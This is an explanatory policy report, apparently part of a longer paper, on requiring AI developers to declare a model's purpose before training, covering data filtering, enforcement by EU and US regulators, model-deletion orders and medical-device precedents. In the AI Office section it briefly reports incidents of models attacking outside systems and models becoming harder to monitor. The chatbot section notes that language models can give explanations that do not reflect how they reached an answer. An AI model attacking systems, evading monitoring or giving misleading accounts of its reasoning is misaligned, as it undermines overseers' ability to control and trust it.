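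Ordinary users can lose out in a less obvious way, because a model that lacks a subject may still answer questions about it. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, some answers were gibberish, but others sounded sensible and were wrong, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Further training could fix part of this. When trained to refuse medical questions, models that had learned with the medical words removed were about twice as likely as the unfiltered model to do so, and they still answered other questions normally. Models filtered by whole documents were poor at identifying which questions to refuse. Even the better models had difficulty distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily allow questions about nerves but forbid questions about infections.

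### Specialised models against general ones

In results from 2025 and 2026, general models mostly outperformed specialised ones at work that involves language and reasoning. Some writers had argued that little is lost by building narrow AI, because a specialised model does its own job at least as well as a general one. OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, with a model it had trained further for programming and equipped with hand-written contest strategies. It scored 213 points. In February 2025 the company reported that o3, a more capable general reasoning model, had scored 396 on the same problems without such strategies, enough for a gold medal.

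In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The following year, a version of its general model Gemini reached gold. That version had received extra training in mathematics, so specialisation still helped, but as an addition to a general model. Moonshot AI took a similar approach in 2026, training K3.1 Pro on hundreds of fields together, and says the model improved in all of them. On a test of programming agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

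A law that required developers to train language models only for a limited purpose would probably make those models worse at that purpose. For example, a coding assistant that had never read about accounting would be less useful to someone writing accounting software.

Specialised models do better where the data are not text. AlphaFold learned from protein structures, Evo 2 from DNA, and the best machine-learning weather forecasters from weather records. Specialised models also suit small, well-defined jobs. To decide which tokens were medical, Rathi and Radford trained a pair of models with 122 million weights between them. The pair scored 0.880 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.812 for a general-purpose model with 395 million. Most of the gain came from a better design, and narrow data contributed little. When the researchers replaced half of the training text with medical papers,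 the score on web pages stayed almost the same, at 0.877. Still, the result shows that a company with a modest, fixed task can often avoid the expense of a large general model.

### What a declaration adds

A declaration cannot change what a model has learned. Both versions of K3.1 Pro could have had the same declared uses, programming and office work. The 9.5-point difference between them came from a decision about training material. Declaring uses therefore helps only if it makes developers or customers do something they would not have done anyway. Nobody seems to have compared developers that had to declare uses with similar ones that didn't.

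Requiring developers to state excluded subjects in advance would plausibly make them consider dangerous subjects while they can still filter the data, which has to happen before or during training. A developer that considers these subjects only when it is ready to sell the model has to rely on methods that fine-tuning easily undoes. Statements of intended uses would help less, because a data team can't tell from "customer support" which documents to remove.

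Declarations could also show outsiders what companies have done. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its 2025 model with public weights. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because they worry about competitors and copyright. O'Brien's team found that none of the leading developers had published precise details of what their filters removed, how much, or whether the filtering worked.

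Simply declaring that a model is "for customer service only" could make matters worse if buyers took it as evidence that the model can't do anything else. A declaration would be more informative if it named the removed subjects and gave test scores with and without the removal, as Moonshot did, and reported how well the removal held up under fine-tuning. Only the list of subjects could be ready before training. The scores require a finished model, and the comparison requires a second one, which developers of very large models will seldom want to pay for.

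## Could a declared purpose be enforced?

A declaration can't change what a model has learned, so its value depends on whether anybody can hold the developer to it. Suppose a law required developers to file a declaration before training, and a small company planning a speech model filed this one: "We will use the model to transcribe and route customer calls for banks and shops. We will not use it to estimate anyone's health, or sell it to insurers." An authority could check on the company before training, during training, when the model changes hands, and when somebody uses it. The evidence and the ways of dodging the rule differ at each point.

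### Before training

The authority could easily check that the statement of purpose exists. The GDPR already requires most organisations that process personal data to keep a written record of their purposes and show it to the data protection authority on request. The authority can also demand other information and enter the organisation's premises. A company that breaches purpose limitation risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

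It is harder to show that the company wrote the statement before training the model, because it can change its own records afterward. A register with dated entries, such as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose for risky models, would prevent this.

However, nobody can inspect the company's intentions. If it hopes to sell to insurers one day, it can leave that out of its minutes and declare a purpose broad enough to cover it, such as "analysing speech for business customers". An authority can reject such a statement, as the CNIL rejects "development of a generative AI model". But an official has to read it first, and the company can then submit a longer list of uses.

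Companies may avoid enforcement more easily by declaring no purpose than by declaring a vague one. EPIC, an American privacy group, complained to the EDPB in October 2026 that the board's draft guidelines on web scraping leave out scrapers that don't explicitly intend their datasets for AI training at the outset. Data brokers often scrape huge datasets and sell them to many buyers for many purposes, so the advice to define what they collect and assess the risks beforehand would not apply to them. The GDPR would still bind them, but companies have a reason to leave out a purpose if stating it triggers a duty.

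### During training

The size of a large training run is the easiest thing to observe about it. Twenty thousand chips need a building, a power contract and a supplier, and the EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report how much computation they use. None of this reveals what the model is for, because the chips do the same arithmetic whatever its purpose. The speech company could probably train its model in a few days on one rented machine, so its training run wouldn't be noticed at all.

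An inspector could learn more about a developer's purpose from a small model's training data than from a large language model's. A developer normally needs recordings labelled with the speakers' diagnoses to teach a program to recognise depression, so an inspector who found a column of diagnoses in the speech company's training files would have a strong case that the company intended to detect depression. A large language model's training data would offer no comparable evidence, because almost any text helps the model with almost any task.

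The inspector also has to know that the company used these files. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a test for this in 2023. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training and gives them to a verifier, along with the data and the code. The verifier repeats selected parts of the training run to see whether each snapshot leads to the next. It also checks whether each snapshot is slightly better than expected at predicting the text it has just trained on, an effect that fades with further training. The test could catch a developer that hands over a false dataset, but it wouldn't reveal a second model that the company trained elsewhere and never mentioned. Large developers would also be reluctant to hand over their weights, data and code.

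A developer can also train abroad. The GDPR applies to a company with no office in the EU if it offers services to people there or monitors their behaviour, but European inspectors can't enter its data centre. The AI Act generally applies once the model reaches the EU market, and by then the developer's own documents may be the only evidence of what it planned.

Insiders are probably the best source of evidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a tool through which people who work with providers can confidentially report violations of the AI Act. An engineer at the speech company who saw colleagues labelling calls by diagnosis could compare that with the company's written declaration. But the Act doesn't oblige anyone to keep to a purpose declared before training, so the tool doesn't cover departures from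 one unless they also violate the Act.

### When the model changes hands

If the speech company sells its model to an insurer, it only has to send a file, and no outsider notices. An authority might find the contract in an audit, and under a purpose rule both companies could be liable. But the insurer could instead buy the whole speech company, so that the model never changes owner. It could also pay for access under another name, collect the model's answers on several thousand recordings, and train its own model to imitate them. Or it could hire a contractor whose finished program contains the model and displays only a premium.

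Some developers that publish their model weights have written limits on use into the licence. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people download, change and redistribute a model but prohibit certain uses. BigScience, an international research project, used one in 2022 for its language model BLOOM, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was released under another that year. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids, among other things, using the model to give medical advice or to make fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version, must impose the same limits on the next recipient. On paper, this is fairly close to a declared purpose that binds each new recipient, except that the licence lists forbidden uses instead of naming a permitted one.

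Limits on a model's use often disappear when programmers build it into software. In 2025 Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, into software on GitHub, where programmers publish code. In 35.5% of the cases, the programmers had dropped restrictive terms by publishing under a more permissive licence. The study didn't measure how often anyone broke those terms. A programmer can drop a ban on medical advice without ever giving any, but the next user won't know the ban existed.

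Meta's licence for its Llama models ruled out military applications. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of the models for military intelligence work. Meta called this unauthorised, but it couldn't take back the model files. Within days Meta relaxed the restriction itself, announcing that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

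Licences depend on the licensor to enforce them, and a company that has given a model away has little reason to spend money suing people who break the terms. Someone harmed by an automated decision isn't a party to the licence.

Hosted access prevents customers from copying or altering the model only while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but it sent them the files, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy on a public forum. Hosting also makes the developer responsible for policing its own paying customers, so an authority would have to check the developer's records as well.

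### When somebody uses the model

The large providers publish usage policies, run automated checks on requests and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Only the provider routinely sees what people ask a hosted model to do, and an authority sees it only if the provider hands over records.

Monitoring works best when the request itself is forbidden. If a customer asks how to make a nerve agent, the provider doesn't need to know why. But a bank training its call staff and an insurer looking for depressed applicants might both ask the speech model to "transcribe this call and describe how the caller sounds". They differ in what they do with the answer, which the provider never sees. Some business customers also arrange for the provider not to store their requests, and banned customers can come back under new names.

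Providers may also notice misuse too late. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. It banned the accounts once it discovered the campaign.

The AI Act will help enforce declared purposes for high-risk systems. From December 2027, deployers of systems for the uses listed in Annex III will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and an inspector could read them. For most other uses, an authority has to wait for a complaint, and people rarely complain if they don't know a system has scored them.

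The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has become less willing to hold developers responsible for what their customers might do. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, to stop offering a service that could generate product reviews. In December 2025 it withdrew the order by two votes to none. According to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, the commissioners found that the case had relied largely on the possibility that customers could misuse the tool, not on anything deceptive Rytr had done. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC still pursues companies that make false statements about their AI products. A developer that broke its own declaration could fall into that group, so a declared purpose might be easier to enforce in the US as a promise to customers than as a limit on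 technology.

### Models trained unlawfully

Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a European regulator that discovers a breach after the model exists can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. The measure must be proportionate. The regulator may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would be enough.

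The later use of the model is a separate problem, for which the EDPB distinguishes three scenarios. Suppose the speech company trained on recorded calls without any legal basis:

- **The company runs the model itself, and the model still contains personal data.** If an authority has ordered the company to delete the data, it can't go on processing them in the model. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the breach should count in the assessment, because callers may not expect any of this.
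- **The company passes the model to a bank, and the model still contains personal data.** The authority examines each company's own processing. The bank should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach, and the check should be more thorough if the risks are greater. If the model came in a high-risk system with a signed EU declaration of conformity, the authority may take that into account, but it doesn't settle the matter.
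- **The company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** The GDPR no longer applies to running the model, so the earlier breach doesn't affect the bank. The authority can still take action over the training and the anonymisation.

This part of the EDPB's opinion covers only training without a legal basis. If the speech company had collected the calls lawfully and then trained on them for an incompatible purpose, an authority would have the same corrective powers, but it would have to work out the consequences for the bank without the opinion's guidance.

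### The American orders to delete models

The FTC has gone further than European authorities in making companies destroy models. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, and the law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to a 2019 settlement over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. That settlement covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data.

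The best-known order concerns Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photographs. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), the app launched in 2015 and added a feature in February 2017 that used face recognition to organise photos. The company told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they switched it on, which was untrue for many of them. It also used their photographs to develop face recognition software for business customers. In May 2021, the FTC (2021) finalised a settlement that required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos and videos. According to Mintz, the company had ninety days to do so.

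Other cases followed:

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its Kurbo app, 2022 | It collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. | Delete the data and any algorithms built on them, and pay $1.5 million |
| Edmodo, an online platform for schools, 2023 | It used pupils' data for advertising, although schools could authorise only educational uses. | Delete models built on data it had no valid permission to collect |
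| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, 2023 | It ran face recognition in its shops that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. | Stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years, delete the images and the algorithms built on them, and direct third parties to do the same |

Everalbum and Edmodo both received data for one purpose and used it for another. But the FTC based its case against Everalbum on a broken promise and its case against Edmodo on the limits of a school's consent. If Everalbum had told its users beforehand that it would build face recognition from their photos, and they had agreed, the FTC would have had a much weaker case. The Everalbum order also required express consent from users before the company applied face recognition to their photos. Only the Rite Aid order banned a use of the technology outright, and there the FTC objected to how the system treated shoppers,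 regardless of any purpose stated before training.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy has since spread beyond unlawfully collected data and litigants and other enforcers have begun to ask for it. The FTC may be losing interest. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador, who told a conference in spring 2026 that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained on the table.

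### What deletion can reach

Everalbum could comply because it knew which photos had come from its users and had kept its models private. A deletion order does much less when the developer has published the weights, since the developer can only erase its own copy. CyberScoop reports that experts consider deletion effective because it costs a company so much, but that cost is also a reason for regulators to hesitate. The EDPB makes financial feasibility part of the test, so a small company that trained a speech model in three days is much more likely to be ordered to delete it than a large company that spent hundreds of millions on its model.

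Deleting one person's data from a large model is close to impossible. The EDPB accepts this in its 2026 draft on web scraping, according to *Privacy World*, a blog by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs. Developers can filter what the model puts out, but the data stay in the weights. The blog compares this with search engines, which the Court of Justice has treated with some leniency. A search engine can remove a result about one person on request, and anyone can check that it has. This can't be done with a trained model, but the EDPB extends the same leniency to developers.

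These limits strengthen the case for acting before training, when a regulator can still keep the data out.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) calls it the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The Garante accused the company of failing to report a data breach, inform people adequately, check users' ages and run an information campaign the regulator had ordered. It also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that it had identified a legal basis for processing personal data to train the models behind ChatGPT before it started doing so.

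The last finding is the closest any European authority has come to punishing a developer for not putting a decision in writing before training. The Garante asked for evidence of a decision the developer should have made by a certain date, and didn't have to prove that the training harmed anybody. An authority could enforce a declared purpose in the same way.

A judge suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (2026) annulled the entire decision without examining any of the alleged breaches. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main office. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its European establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had opened the penalty proceedings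 and more than eight months before it decided them. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by that date, and it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland as soon as the Irish establishment existed.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), calls this a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. *Establish, Then Escape* is more pessimistic, doubting that the Irish authority can punish conduct from before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, and if it cannot, nobody can. The paper adds that about a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU, and that on the court's reasoning DeepSeek could end all those cases by setting one up there. The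 Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) had questioned the size of the fine but considered the findings difficult to contest.

National authorities would face the same difficulty if they used these rules to enforce a duty to declare a purpose before training. New developers often have no European office when they start, which is when they would have to make the declaration.

### Private messages in Ireland

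Ireland's Data Protection Commission has so far done more by talking to companies than by fining them. In its September 2026 report, it describes its supervision of AI products as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. It tries to influence a product's design before the company processes any data. The commission reports that such contacts about AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2025.

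The Data Protection Commission's *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026) reports the clearest result. Several companies offering AI agents that connect to a user's email and messages had planned to train their models on data from those messages, obtained through people's interactions with the agents. They committed not to after the regulator objected. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion and incompatible with the GDPR, partly because people who write to the user may not know that an agent is reading their messages. Several companies also made commitments about specially protected data, such as health records, and those talks continue.

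The result looks like purpose limitation, although the regulator doesn't name the principle. An agent may read a message to answer it, but the company may not use the same message to train a model. The regulator also acted before any model was trained on the data, a protection that no deletion order can provide. But it hasn't named the companies, so outsiders can't check whether they keep their commitments. It says it will work to ensure that they do and take further action where necessary.

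The companies have made no promises about what their models are for. They can train on other data and sell the resulting models to the same customers as before.

### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office has had full powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation sets out how providers must give access and how independent experts take part; its text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with technical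 talks with providers and use its formal powers only when the talks aren't enough.

The office soon used its power to demand information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for the providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests and that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Uuk writes that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which their models had attacked outside systems. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Nobody has reported a request about whether a provider keeps to its stated uses, and it is hard to see what the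 office could do with the answer, because the Act lets it penalise a provider for omitting the intended tasks from its documentation but doesn't confine the model to those tasks.

The European Commission has one power that could make a declaration binding. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a provider may offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, which the Commission can then make legally binding and close the matter. A provider could promise, for example, to supply a model only to vetted security teams. The Commission could then enforce the provider's own limit on use, but only for the most capable models and only after a problem had come up.

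The office has too few staff for this. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In August, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models, with about 40 more posts planned for 2027. Those 71 amount to fewer than two and a half people for each company that received a request in August, and testing models would add to their work. If a general duty to declare uses covered small models too, the authority in charge would have to read thousands of statements.

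### Whether weak enforcement is worth having

Supporters of declarations can reply that few laws are enforced against everyone who breaks them. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns, but a return still matters because the taxpayer has signed it. A declared purpose would work similarly. If the speech company later sold its model to an insurer, a prosecutor would only have to prove that the company had ruled out the sale, not that the sale was harmful. If the declaration was public, the insurer could hardly claim to have bought the model in good faith. An employee with doubts would also have something definite to report.

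The Everalbum case supports this, since the FTC built it by comparing the company's conduct with its own statements. But Everalbum had made those statements voluntarily. If a law punishes only broken promises, companies learn to promise less, so for declarations to be useful, the law would have to require them and specify their contents.

The main danger is that developers could meet the requirement with paperwork alone. The blog *Privacy World* makes this criticism of the EDPB's draft on scraping, arguing that compliance depends more on a "defensible record of diligence" than on any measurable reduction in the intrusion. A developer with a legal department will produce such a record for a declared purpose too, and a dishonest developer will write a false one.

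How much a declaration helps therefore depends on what the developer has to put in it. An auditor could check "we will not sell to insurers" against the speech company's invoices, and "we will not train on diagnoses" against its training files. A stated purpose such as "to transcribe and route customer calls" gives the auditor much less to check, because the company could do that while also selling the same model for something else.

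## What happens in medicine, where makers must already declare a use?

Makers of medicines and medical devices must already declare what a product is for before they sell it. Since 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required proof that new drugs work for their stated uses, and in 1976 Congress extended the FDA's powers over devices. Medicine therefore offers the best available evidence of how declaring a use works in practice.

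### What the stated use decides

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A company that sold the hospital's depression model "to help psychiatrists diagnose depression" would be selling a device. If the company put the same weights in an app that tells people how cheerful they sound, the app might not be a device.

A device's intended use and risk also determine its class and the proof its maker needs. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale for the same use, a route called 510(k) clearance. The riskiest devices, such as heart valves, need full approval, usually based on clinical trials. According to the FDA, a maker that plans a major change to a cleared device's intended use has to file again.

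The EU has similar rules. Article 2(12) of the Medical Device Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) takes a device's intended purpose from the maker's label, instructions, sales materials and clinical evaluation, much as the AI Act does for AI systems. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an outside body must check it, and the class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Article 7 forbids advertising that suggests uses beyond those assessed.

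American regulators can look beyond what the maker publishes. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017) explains that the FDA first reads the intended use from the maker's application, especially the draft label, and can consider much wider evidence once the device is on sale. Under the current rule, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), that evidence includes the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect* (2021) notes that the FDA no longer needs a promotional claim to establish intent. A company that sold the depression model only to psychiatric clinics, without making any medical claim, could still be selling a medical device.

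The rule also protects makers. If the FDA has authorised a device for one use or exempted it from notification, the maker's knowledge that doctors use it for something else isn't enough on its own to show that the maker intends that other use. The protection covers only these devices, so by its wording it wouldn't help a developer that had never sought authorisation and knew that patients were diagnosing themselves with its product. A later seller that intends a different use must supply suitable labelling. Similarly, the AI Act makes a company that repurposes a system take on the provider's duties.

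### The doctor is free to ignore the label

The declaration binds the seller but not the doctor. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* explains that once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it to any patient for any other use, a practice known as off-label prescribing. In a case about medical devices, the US Supreme Court called off-label use an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's task of regulating devices without directly interfering in the practice of medicine.

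Researchers have measured off-label prescribing in several ways. Radley and colleagues (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, compared the diagnoses American doctors gave for 160 common drugs with the drugs' approved uses, and graded the evidence for each pairing of drug and diagnosis. Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, used records from Quebec clinics where doctors entered the reason for each prescription. The Rheumatologist reports the resulting shares of off-label use. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, matched 1.6 million American prescriptions with patients' reported illnesses.

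| Study | Data | Off-label share | Share of off-label use with weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radley and colleagues | US, 2001 | 21% | 73% |
| Eguale and colleagues | Quebec, 2005–2009 | 11.8% | 80.9% |
| Blankart and Lichtenberg | US, 2016–2021 | 25% or 44% | Not graded |

In the American data from 2001, about 15% of all use was therefore both off-label and poorly supported. The last row has two figures because there are two tests for whether a prescription is on-label. For the lower figure, the drug must be approved for any illness the patient has. For the higher one, it must be approved for the illness linked to that prescription. Even in medicine, with its detailed records, researchers find it hard to tell what people are using a product for.

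Off-label use can cause harm. In Quebec, patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on off-label prescriptions and 12.5 on approved ones. After adjusting for differences between patients, Eguale and colleagues estimated that the rate was 44% higher for off-label use. It was 54% higher for off-label uses without strong evidence and 10% higher for those with strong evidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that harm depends more on whether anyone has tested a use than on whether the maker declared it. However, the study was observational, so the results may partly reflect doctors trying unproven uses on sicker patients.

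Banning off-label use would also have serious drawbacks. Companies seldom test drugs on children, so the label often doesn't cover them. In the studies reviewed in *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, the off-label share for children ranged from 3.3% outside hospitals in Italy to 94% in an Irish neonatal intensive care unit. Doctors also find new uses quickly. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a finding that off-label use reached up to 43% of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval.

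China's 2021 Physician Law regulates the prescriber, allowing off-label use if the evidence supports it, no better treatment exists and the patient consents. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that in one hospital's obstetrics department, the share of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9% among inpatients and from 8.3% to 2.5% among outpatients between the first halves of 2021 and 2022. A before-and-after comparison in one department is weak evidence, but the law targets the uses that the Quebec study associated with harm.

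### What happens to sellers who go beyond the label

The seller, by contrast, can face large penalties for promoting an undeclared use. The three best-known American cases also involved other accusations, such as false claims about effectiveness or kickbacks to doctors:

| Company | What it promoted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Warner-Lambert, 2004 | Neurontin (gabapentin), approved as an add-on treatment for epilepsy, for bipolar disorder, pain and migraine | Guilty plea and $430 million |
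| Pfizer, 2009 | The painkiller Bextra, for uses and doses the FDA had declined to approve | A subsidiary's guilty plea and $2.3 billion, which also settled claims about other drugs |
| GlaxoSmithKline, 2012 | The antidepressant Paxil for under-18s, and Wellbutrin for weight loss | Guilty plea and $3 billion, which also covered unreported safety data |

Radley and colleagues found that 83% of gabapentin's use in 2001 was off-label, the highest share of any drug they singled out. Warner-Lambert had promoted the drug, sold as Neurontin, for bipolar disorder even though a trial had found that a placebo worked as well or better. The case began when David Franklin, a former employee, sued in 1996, and it took eight years to resolve. Neurontin's sales in 2003 were about $2.7 billion, roughly six times the penalty.

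American courts have since made such cases harder to bring. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a salesman who had promoted a narcolepsy drug for unapproved uses, ruling that the government couldn't prosecute truthful speech about a lawful use. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter critical of the drug industry, complained that companies challenging the promotion rules often found sympathetic judges. A US law that confined AI developers to their declared uses would probably face the same objection if it restricted what they could truthfully tell customers.

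### Declaring changes in advance

Normally the maker of a medical device must apply again before making a significant change. That is awkward for AI software, which developers want to retrain as they collect more data. The FDA proposed a solution in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The solution is a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without applying again. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, a plan has three parts:

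- a description of the specific changes;
- a protocol for developing and testing each change, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Plans are optional, but a maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device. The FDA can have the device seized or seek a court order.

In September 2022, Caption Health, a Californian company, asked the FDA to approve a plan for changing its software. The software estimates from an ultrasound video how much of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber leaves with each beat. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* lists four permitted changes: training on more data, accepting additional views of the heart, making the code more efficient and making it run faster. After any change, the typical error of estimates that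 combine several views must stay below 9.2 percentage points, compared with expert cardiologists' estimates. The original version's error was 7.2 points. The plan also limits how often the company may reuse a set of test cases, because a developer that keeps testing on the same patients can end up tuning its software to those patients. The software doesn't learn while in use, and every American customer is meant to run the same version.

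Another company, IMVARIA, has already used its plan. Its Fibresolve software looks for a serious lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in chest scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which was partly written by company employees, describes a second version that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The study tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Among the 137 with the most suitable scans, the new version correctly identified 23 of the 40 people with the disease, one more than the old version, and raised two fewer false alarms. The improvement could be due to chance, but the plan didn't require the new version to be better. Like the original, it had to catch more than 30% of the people with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it. It also couldn't be more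 than ten percentage points worse than the old version on either measure. These limits are generous, since the old version already missed almost half the cases in this group.

Only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The study it covers, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), found that 72% of the plans publicly reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the maker would notify users.

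A change control plan comes close to what an AI developer could honestly promise before training, since it commits the maker to tests and pass marks without requiring it to predict the results. The AI Act also lets providers of high-risk systems plan changes in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail providers must give. The paper treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model. Caption Health could set a meaningful pass mark because its software estimates one number that cardiologists can also measure, but nobody has a comparable figure for a chatbot's ability to give good advice. A plan also doesn't let the maker move to a new intended use, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses.

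### Chatbots that answer medical questions

Millions of people ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms, but the FDA has not regulated those chatbots as medical devices merely because they can answer. Regulation again depends on intended use, and the developers disclaim a medical one. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

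The FDA doesn't always accept such a disclaimer. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP called this a wellness feature, but the FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high blood pressure. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that interprets blood tests.

But in January 2026, the agency relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies could offer software that simply provides information without FDA regulation. For tools aimed at health professionals, the new guidance stresses that the professional should be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. This condition is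 hard for a language model to meet because it can give a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

Products with an explicit medical purpose face a stricter test. When the FDA's digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any such device. A start-up that offers a chatbot to treat depression needs authorisation, while a general chatbot that has the same conversation with a depressed user may not. This gives developers a reason to declare less. The AI Act creates the same incentive by making developers' duties depend on a system's stated purpose.

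### What carries over to AI models

A drug company must file its plans with the FDA before testing a drug on people and declare a use before selling it, but it needn't settle the final use when chemists first make the compound. Pfizer tested sildenafil as a heart drug in the early 1990s, noticed that it caused erections in male volunteers, and won approval in 1998 to sell it as Viagra for erectile dysfunction. In 2005, after new trials, the FDA approved the same compound for high blood pressure in the lungs. A rule that held Pfizer to its original purpose would have prevented both approvals. The medical precedent supports requiring AI developers to declare and prove a use before release, but not requiring them to fix one before training.

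The declaration also matters because the maker has to prove it. Drug trials test whether the drug works for the stated illness in the stated patients, whereas a developer that lists "translation, programming and customer support" hasn't shown that its model does any of them well. Device regulation is weaker on this point, since 510(k) clearance doesn't generally require a clinical trial. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of 950 AI devices were associated with 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation.

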